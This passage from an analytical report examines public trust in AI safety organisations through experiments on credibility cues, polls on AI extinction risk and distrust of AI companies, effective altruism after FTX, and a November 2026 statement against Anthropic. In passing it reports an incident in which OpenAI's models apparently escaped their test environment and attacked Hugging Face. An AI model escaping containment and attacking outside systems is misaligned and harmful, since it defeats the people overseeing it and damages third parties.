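Few people could name a safety organisation, so a hostile article may be the first thing they read about one. Like Barnes's participants, who knew nothing about Dr Martinez, such readers look for cues to credibility. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* combined 18 experiments with 14,188 participants and found that cues such as who had posted something, or how many others approved, raised its perceived credibility by about 0.31 standard deviations. Cues about the source had a larger effect than cues about other people's approval. AI researchers may also start at a disadvantage. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reported that in surveys from 2023 to 2025 Americans were more suspicious of AI researchers than of climate scientists.

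An unknown group can reach people through someone they already know. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. The creator's audience already trusts the creator, but critics can point to the payment as a conflict of interest, which was one of the more damaging accusations in Barnes's experiments.

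The effect of repeated attacks is harder to judge, because these experiments mostly involved one exposure and a questionnaire straight afterwards. The effect of one article may fade within days, but someone who reads every month that AI warnings are a sales trick may come to take it for granted. Outside the laboratory, people also read replies to an attack, including some from people they trust more than the critic. It is therefore unclear whether an effect of 0.4 or 0.5 in an experiment overstates or understates what a year of bad press would do.

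### Experiments with messengers on AI

Several recent studies have varied who speaks about AI without attacking the speaker. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when it was attributed to a scientist and by 30 when it was attributed to a news outlet. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for a smart fridge. But scientists and journalists are both fairly ordinary sources for such a claim, and a less ordinary one, such as Elon Musk, might have produced a different result.

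Two American research projects asked about Musk. One, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. Many took Musk's warnings about AI seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building what he warned about. So people can accept a warning and distrust the person who gives it, as the German study of Facebook comments would suggest.

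Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of this, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were not a representative sample and Engagious changed other parts of the script too. Still, an argument based on an incident is plausibly harder to dismiss than one based on who is worried, because critics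 have to dispute what happened and can't just question someone's motives.

Appeals to expert opinion have also had mixed results. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested arguments for AI risk in an informal series of polls of about 570 Americans, and the argument from expert opinion raised people's estimates of the risk least. A reader of the results plausibly suggested that this argument reassured people, because it said experts put the chance of extinction at about 5 per cent, while participants had started with an average of 24 per cent. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. These polls are weak evidence, since one "argument" was actually about AI and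 music, and people found it roughly as compelling as the rest. By contrast, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reported that telling people what scientists agreed on raised support for beneficial uses of AI in two preregistered experiments.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by Bill Joy, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary *Wired* article. The passages differed in both author and content, a common difficulty, so either could explain a difference in the experts' reactions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) came closer to testing an attack on a speaker's motives. In one study, it told some participants about the motives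 of the speaker they were about to meet, but that speaker was a chatbot rather than a person.

A direct test would show participants the same extinction claim, attributed to a company head, a professor or a safety organisation, followed by an attack on the speaker's motives, a criticism of the evidence or nothing. A separate group would never see the claim, so that researchers could tell whether an attack merely cancels the warning's effect or leaves people less worried than if they had never heard it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would require about 100 people in each group. An effect of 0.1, which seems quite possible for one newspaper article, would require about 1,570.

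### Leading with jobs and children

Safety organisations could avoid some of these attacks by talking about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, though their aim is to get the public to act rather than to protect reputations. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore advise campaigners to begin with harms people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release and independent audits.

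Researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The abstract says that existential risk was lowest "across all demographics", but in the results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

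This method ranks messages well, but it can't show that any of them fails. Even if all 18 would persuade someone to sign a petition, one would still rank last. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. A single odd line about a chatbot therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and one line could have lowered another theme's average in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few messages and have no direct evidence that their psychological explanations hold for AI.

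Later results do not fit well with the idea that people cannot bear to think about death or cannot grasp exponential growth. If either were the obstacle, the Hugging Face story should not have helped, yet Engagious found that it made catastrophe believable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. People who choose to attend such a discussion are hardly typical, but some newcomers can evidently listen to the argument without recoiling from it. The difficulty in 2025 may have been that the danger sounded made up.

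Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy is open to the objection that it hides what the organisations most fear. If a group campaigns about chatbots and children while its staff worry most about extinction, a reporter could accuse it, with some justification, of hiding its real agenda, and could quote the public paper that sets out the strategy. Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellowships drew its force from a similar suspicion. An organisation that becomes less candid to avoid ridicule may give critics a legitimate reason to attack its motives that they previously lacked.

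Trippenbach and colleagues could answer that every campaign chooses what to emphasise, and that someone can care about both unemployment and extinction. That is true, and it is a good defence for a group that states both concerns on its website and when reporters ask, but a weaker one for a group that mentions extinction only to donors. Trippenbach and colleagues also admit a practical problem. Anger about chatbots and children might produce age limits and warning labels, which would do nothing to stop a dangerous model, and a campaign that never mentioned such a model would have little ground to object.

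Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction did not make readers care less about present harms. The script that worked best for Engagious began with jobs, data centres and children, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then raised the possibility that AI by itself could threaten humanity. Participants in the first round had supported the proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which suggests that a campaign for those measures would lose little by being open about that fear.

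## How far the public trusts safety organisations

In September 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they worried about AI threatening human survival, and most also distrusted the people who run AI companies. These answers don't measure trust in safety organisations, since someone can hold both views without having heard of the Center for AI Safety. Pollsters have often asked about AI risk and AI company leaders but hardly ever about safety organisations, so the evidence on trust in them comes from a few surveys that asked about something similar.

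### Belief in the danger

Five national polls came out in the month after Coxon's resignation. News organisations published four, and a university ran the fifth. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of American adults were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

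That question is easy to answer yes to, because "could potentially" covers remote possibilities, and a person who puts the chance at 1 per cent might truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. When the same poll asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73 per cent may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government rather than a machine that escapes control.

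Politico asked about likelihood instead of concern. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. While 17 per cent were almost certain that it could, 22 per cent thought the risk very small or non-existent. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70 per cent saw a moderate or higher risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump's, a smaller gap than one might expect after Trump's "hoax" posts. These answers do not show that anyone was terrified, since people can think a disaster fairly likely and rarely think about it.

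The other polls bear less directly on the extinction claim. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. That AI could harm people is a much weaker claim than that it could kill everyone. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who think so at 64 per cent in October, but people can also think this because they fear for their jobs or electricity bills.

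### Trust in AI companies

Quinnipiac also asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies. Three per cent had a lot of trust in them and 21 per cent had some, while 74 per cent had little (29 per cent) or none (45 per cent).

Because the same people answered both questions, it is possible to work out how many must have been both concerned about survival and distrustful of the leaders. The smallest possible overlap is

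73 + 74 − 100 = 47 per cent.

At least 47 per cent of Americans distrusted the heads of AI companies and still worried about the danger that several of those heads had described. People who distrust the best-known proponents of a claim therefore don't necessarily dismiss it, although distrust may have reduced the number who worried.

Politico's poll came closer to asking about attacks on motives. Most people already thought poorly of AI companies at the time, but only 26 per cent of respondents thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, which is the accusation columnists make most often. The other respondents did not necessarily believe that the leaders were sincere, because some probably had no opinion.

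People seem to distrust the companies more for their conduct. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Coxon made the same complaint, and safety organisations make it too.

### Whether opinion changed

Several of these polls came with headlines about rising fear, but most of the obvious comparisons can't show that opinion has changed, because the pollster didn't ask the same question both times. The earlier YouGov and Pew figures in the table come from a summary in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and Quinnipiac's March figure comes from The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

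| Subject | Earlier result | September 2026 | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac: 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac: 53% | Yes |
| AI has a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos: 36% (August 2026) | Reuters/Ipsos: 39% | Yes |
| Human extinction | YouGov: 37% concerned that AI could end the human race (March 2025) | Quinnipiac: 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival | No |
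| AI companies | Pew: 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (April 2025) | Quinnipiac: 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders | No |

The two pollsters described the danger differently, and "threaten" is weaker than "end", so the difference between 37 per cent and 73 per cent does not show that fear of extinction doubled in 18 months, though it may well have grown. Likewise, a person can distrust Altman and Musk while having some confidence in American companies generally.

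Questions asked in more than one poll suggest that views of AI soured before the autumn. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, more than chance would explain. It fell by two points between March and September, but two polls of about 1,400 people can easily differ by nearly four points through sampling alone, and Quinnipiac itself described the result as little changed. A month of intense publicity about extinction had not made people noticeably gloomier about AI in their own lives, although it may have changed their views on extinction.

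Reuters called its 39 per cent a new high, which was true of a series that had begun only in March. If the August sample was the same size, the margin of error on the change from 36 per cent is

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61/1277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1277) ≈ 3.8 percentage points,

so the three-point rise could be noise.

*Americans Cool Toward AI*, from Gallup's series on business with Bentley University, is the best evidence of change in public trust in companies. It found Americans less likely than in earlier years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The question covers all businesses that use AI, including banks and supermarkets, and few of them have warned about extinction.

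### Whom people would trust for guidance

The Future of Life Institute, itself a safety organisation, commissioned the survey that comes closest to measuring public trust in such organisations. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the firm Bryson Gillette, covers online interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. When asked whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, respondents ranked AI researchers at universities first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents said they trusted nobody.

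In its summary, the institute reports that 69 per cent would most trust AI researchers "both at universities and non-profits" and international bodies. This figure combines three kinds of source, only one of which includes safety organisations, so it is not the share of Americans who trust them. The institute benefits from a finding that the public trusts non-profits, though it also published the ranking that put them behind universities. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe similarly found that university researchers were the group Americans most trusted to develop AI in the public's interest, with 50 per cent expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them.

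"AI researchers at non-profits" is also a flattering description, because it mentions expertise and non-profit status but not donors, campaigns or a call to halt the technology. Someone who trusts such researchers in general might trust one of them less after learning that the researcher works for PauseAI, or that one foundation pays most of the organisation's budget.

Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30 per cent trusted nobody, compared with about 20 per cent of the whole sample. A safety organisation therefore can't assume that everyone it has frightened will turn to it for advice. Conservatives (29 per cent) and people who had never used AI (35 per cent) were also more likely than average to trust no one.

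RAND asked 2,000 adults on its survey panel a different question in March and April 2025 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). It mentioned AI systems becoming more capable and then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. The most common single answer was none of the above. Among those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

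Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of having no opinion, but people would also choose it if they distrusted every institution on the list, or if they wanted a non-profit in charge, since the list didn't include one. The question is also about running AI systems, although they discuss it as a question about oversight. Many people would let an independent group inspect a nuclear power station without wanting it to operate the reactor.

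In RAND's survey, each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, on a ten-point scale, multiplied their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23. The figure was about 1.12 for the US government and 0.91 for private firms. The desire for oversight therefore seems to push people towards some institutions and away from companies, but the survey can't show whether a safety organisation would gain from it.

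### Competence without trust

One survey measured something close to competence and honesty, the two parts of credibility. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Respondents rated scientists on 13 qualities from 1 to 5. The centre asked 1,538 people about climate scientists in November 2023. It asked 1,555 people about AI scientists in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025.

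| Quality | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.26 | 2.33 |

By 2025 Americans rated AI scientists only 0.18 points below climate scientists on competence but 0.65 points below them on trustworthiness. The public apparently thinks that people who work on AI know what they are doing, but is less sure that they mean well. If the same is true of safety researchers, they are more vulnerable to articles that question their motives than to articles that question their expertise.

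The survey's findings may not apply to safety organisations. Respondents rated AI scientists, a term that covers both people training OpenAI's next model and people trying to stop it. They gave their worst score for unintended consequences, which suggests that they had builders in mind. Safety researchers might therefore score better, but newspapers often call both groups AI scientists, so the public may not distinguish between them.

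Polls show some public support for independent checks on AI, whoever carries them out. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Earlier Gallup research found majority support for testing by independent experts. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which reviewed 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, concluded that people trusted neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own. An evaluator such as METR could fill that gap, but support for independent checks does not mean that the public would trust a particular evaluator, especially one that most people have never heard of.

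### How many people know the organisations

Rethink Priorities, a research group with close links to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 to find out how many had heard of the movement and the organisations associated with it. Name recognition is hard to measure because some people say they have heard of things they haven't. In this survey, 8 per cent of respondents said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented.

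By the same method, 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism. The researchers asked those people to explain it and, from their answers, estimated that between 1 and 2 per cent of adults had some real idea of what it was, and that less than 1 per cent clearly understood it. About 4 per cent claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that provides much of the money for AI safety, though some of them were probably mistaken too. About as many people claimed to have heard of Bostrom as of a made-up name. By comparison, 62 per cent had heard of OpenAI and 63 per cent of Doctors Without Borders.

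Neither effective altruism nor Open Philanthropy is a safety organisation, and the survey predates the publicity of 2026, which may have made a few groups better known. Still, the Center for AI Safety and METR are probably far less familiar than OpenAI. Most Americans who say they trust or distrust "AI researchers at non-profits" are therefore judging a category rather than any particular group's record.

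Most people have no opinion of any particular safety organisation, which limits how much hostile coverage can damage its public reputation. A pollster who asked about trust in METR by name would need to offer "never heard of it" as an answer and include an invented organisation to detect guessing. Otherwise, the result would mostly reflect how people feel about the words in the name.

### Effective altruism after FTX

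The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is the closest thing to a natural test of whether a scandal can damage a movement like effective altruism. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly promoted the movement and was later convicted of fraud. Major newspapers covered the story for a year, and much of the coverage mentioned effective altruism.

Few people seem to have noticed the connection between effective altruism (EA) and FTX. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, Rethink Priorities examined a YouGov poll that had suggested much wider familiarity with EA. It cut the estimate to 3 per cent after checking whether people had really heard of the term, and to about 1 per cent with a stricter check. This roughly matched its polling from May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed. Awareness did not jump, though with numbers this small a survey could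 easily miss a modest rise.

Of the few people who knew the movement in 2025, 65 to 70 per cent felt positive about it and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. Under the strict test of awareness, those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap is large and statistically significant (*p* = 0.008), but it doesn't show that FTX caused the lower ratings. People who remember the failed cryptocurrency exchange probably follow business news more closely, and may be more sceptical of rich philanthropists for other reasons. The researchers would have needed ratings from the same people before November 2022 to separate these explanations.

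The share of people who recognised FTX fell from 19 to 16 per cent between the summer of 2024 and early 2025. When Rethink Priorities gave people who had never heard of effective altruism a neutral description that mentioned AI as one of its concerns, 57 per cent responded positively and 7 per cent negatively.

The FTX scandal was far worse than any hostile column, yet it barely changed the general public's view of effective altruism, because the public had no view of it. This should not reassure safety organisations much, since they depend on officials, donors, journalists and possible recruits, who are much more likely to have read about FTX or Politico's investigation of Open Philanthropy. A national poll of 2,000 people might include two or three of them, too few to measure their trust.

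### The statement against Anthropic

If the public distrusts AI companies and can't tell them from non-profits, it may come to distrust the non-profits too. A few critics encourage this. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that opposes what it calls the censorship industry, described METR as "Anthropic's favored" evaluator and AI safety experts as a partisan class that only pretends to be neutral. It also complained that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders, which has nothing to do with testing AI models. It is fair to ask whether an evaluator can be independent of a company that decides what it may see, but having access is not evidence of bias.

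In November 2026 several safety organisations publicly distanced themselves from Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. It said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the heads of the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.

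Other signatories had little in common with them. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a list running from AI ethicists to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. It included Gary Marcus, the philosopher Huw Price and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. A sceptic could point out that some signatories, such as a co-founder of Hugging Face, run AI businesses of their own. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the list had more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

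The Center for AI Safety slightly understated its role in the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, its newsletter said that the centre had led the statement, and the statement's website gives the centre's email addresses for press enquiries. Constantin's report named the organiser in its first paragraph, so its readers were not misled, but a group that accuses a company of misleading branding should have been equally clear in its own announcement.

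The statement attacks motives in much the same terms as Newport's essay on "doom trolling". But Newport used Anthropic's conduct to cast doubt on its warnings, while the signatories' complaint depends on the danger being real enough to make racing towards it reckless. Their complaint is therefore a reason to discount Anthropic's promises, but not the AI risk claim.

Readers may not separate the credibility of AI companies from that of safety organisations. A person who trusts the Center for AI Safety and hears that Anthropic is unsafe should think less of Anthropic but not of the centre. But a person who has heard of neither may conclude only that companies use the phrase "AI safety" to sell shares, and may distrust the centre because the phrase is in its name. The centre also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of leading AI companies signed, so readers who remember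 it could wonder when the centre changed its view of those companies.

Bryson Gillette's survey hints at who is most likely to confuse AI companies with their critics. People who scored low on a test of their knowledge of what AI can do trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers, and AI company executives and engineers about equally. People who scored high trusted university researchers most, but 26 per cent of them trusted no one. If the low scorers don't distinguish between a company and its critics, bad news about one could harm both. The figures date from a year before the statement, though, and nobody appears to have polled the public on it since. A pollster could test the idea cheaply by showing the statement to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone how far they trust Anthropic, the centre and METR.

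### What a poll can't separate

None of these surveys can separate the effect of hostile coverage on trust from the effect of everything else that reached the public in September. In the Reuters poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for slower development. Those people saw respectful stories, hostile stories and the events themselves within the same fortnight.

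Comparing the audiences of different outlets gives limited evidence of how coverage affects trust, because people choose outlets that suit opinions they already have. Walter and colleagues made such a comparison and found that political ideology and news habits together accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in views of climate scientists but about 7 per cent for AI scientists in 2025. Ideology alone accounted for 31 per cent of the variation for climate scientists and 2 per cent for AI scientists, so news habits added roughly 18 and 5 points respectively.

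This method detects only differences between audiences, so it cannot rule out that the press contributed substantially to distrust of AI scientists. If every outlet had covered AI in the same suspicious tone, all their readers might have become more distrustful together, and the analysis would have found no difference between them. Walter and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the link between news exposure and perceptions is causal. Their data also predate Trump's posts, which may since have made the subject more partisan.

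Small audiences cause another problem. Suppose that 5 per cent of adults read a hostile article about a safety organisation, and that their trust in it falls by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Average trust in the whole country then falls by only half a point. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25, two separate polls of 2,000 people have a margin of error on the change of

1.96 × 25 × √(2/2000) ≈ 1.5 points,

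three times the effect. A pollster would need about 39,000 people in each poll to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. (The numbers are invented, but 5 per cent may be generous for an article about a group most people have never heard of.)

Panel data would do much better. A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, and researchers can link their answers to a record of what they read, with their permission, for instance through software that logs the news pages they open. The analysis would then estimate

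T = a + m + b·H + c·N + e

for each person at each date. T is trust in the organisation, a is that person's usual level of trust, and m is whatever affected everybody at that date, such as a break-in by an AI model. H is the number of hostile passages about safety organisations the person saw since the last interview, N is the amount of other AI news, and e is everything left over. The researchers want to know b, the change in trust for each hostile passage. Because a stays the same for each person, a lifelong cynic who reads hostile columns no longer distorts the result.

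In a panel of 5,000, the same 5 per cent would be 250 readers. If people's answers at two dates correlate at 0.7, the margin of error on the difference between readers and non-readers is about 2.5 points, so a 10-point fall would be obvious.

The design has weaknesses. Someone losing faith in an organisation might start seeking out hostile articles, so researchers would need several interviews before the coverage to see whether trust was already falling. People who agree to have their reading logged are unusual, and the software would miss podcasts, television and most of what people hear from friends. When coding the articles, researchers would also have to separate attacks on executives from attacks on non-profits.

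That separation would justify the cost of the panel. If trust in the Center for AI Safety fell among people who had read only attacks on Altman, distrust would be spreading from companies to their critics. If it fell only among people who had read about the centre itself, the centre could worry less about Altman's reputation and more about its own press coverage. At each interview, the researchers should also ask whether people believe AI is dangerous and how much they trust an unrelated charity, such as Doctors Without Borders. If trust in the charity fell equally, the decline would have little to do with AI.

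A national panel would include very few congressional staff, foundation officers or technology reporters. A separate panel of a few hundred of them would be harder to recruit, but they are the people most likely to read a hostile article about a safety organisation and then decide whether to talk to the organisation.
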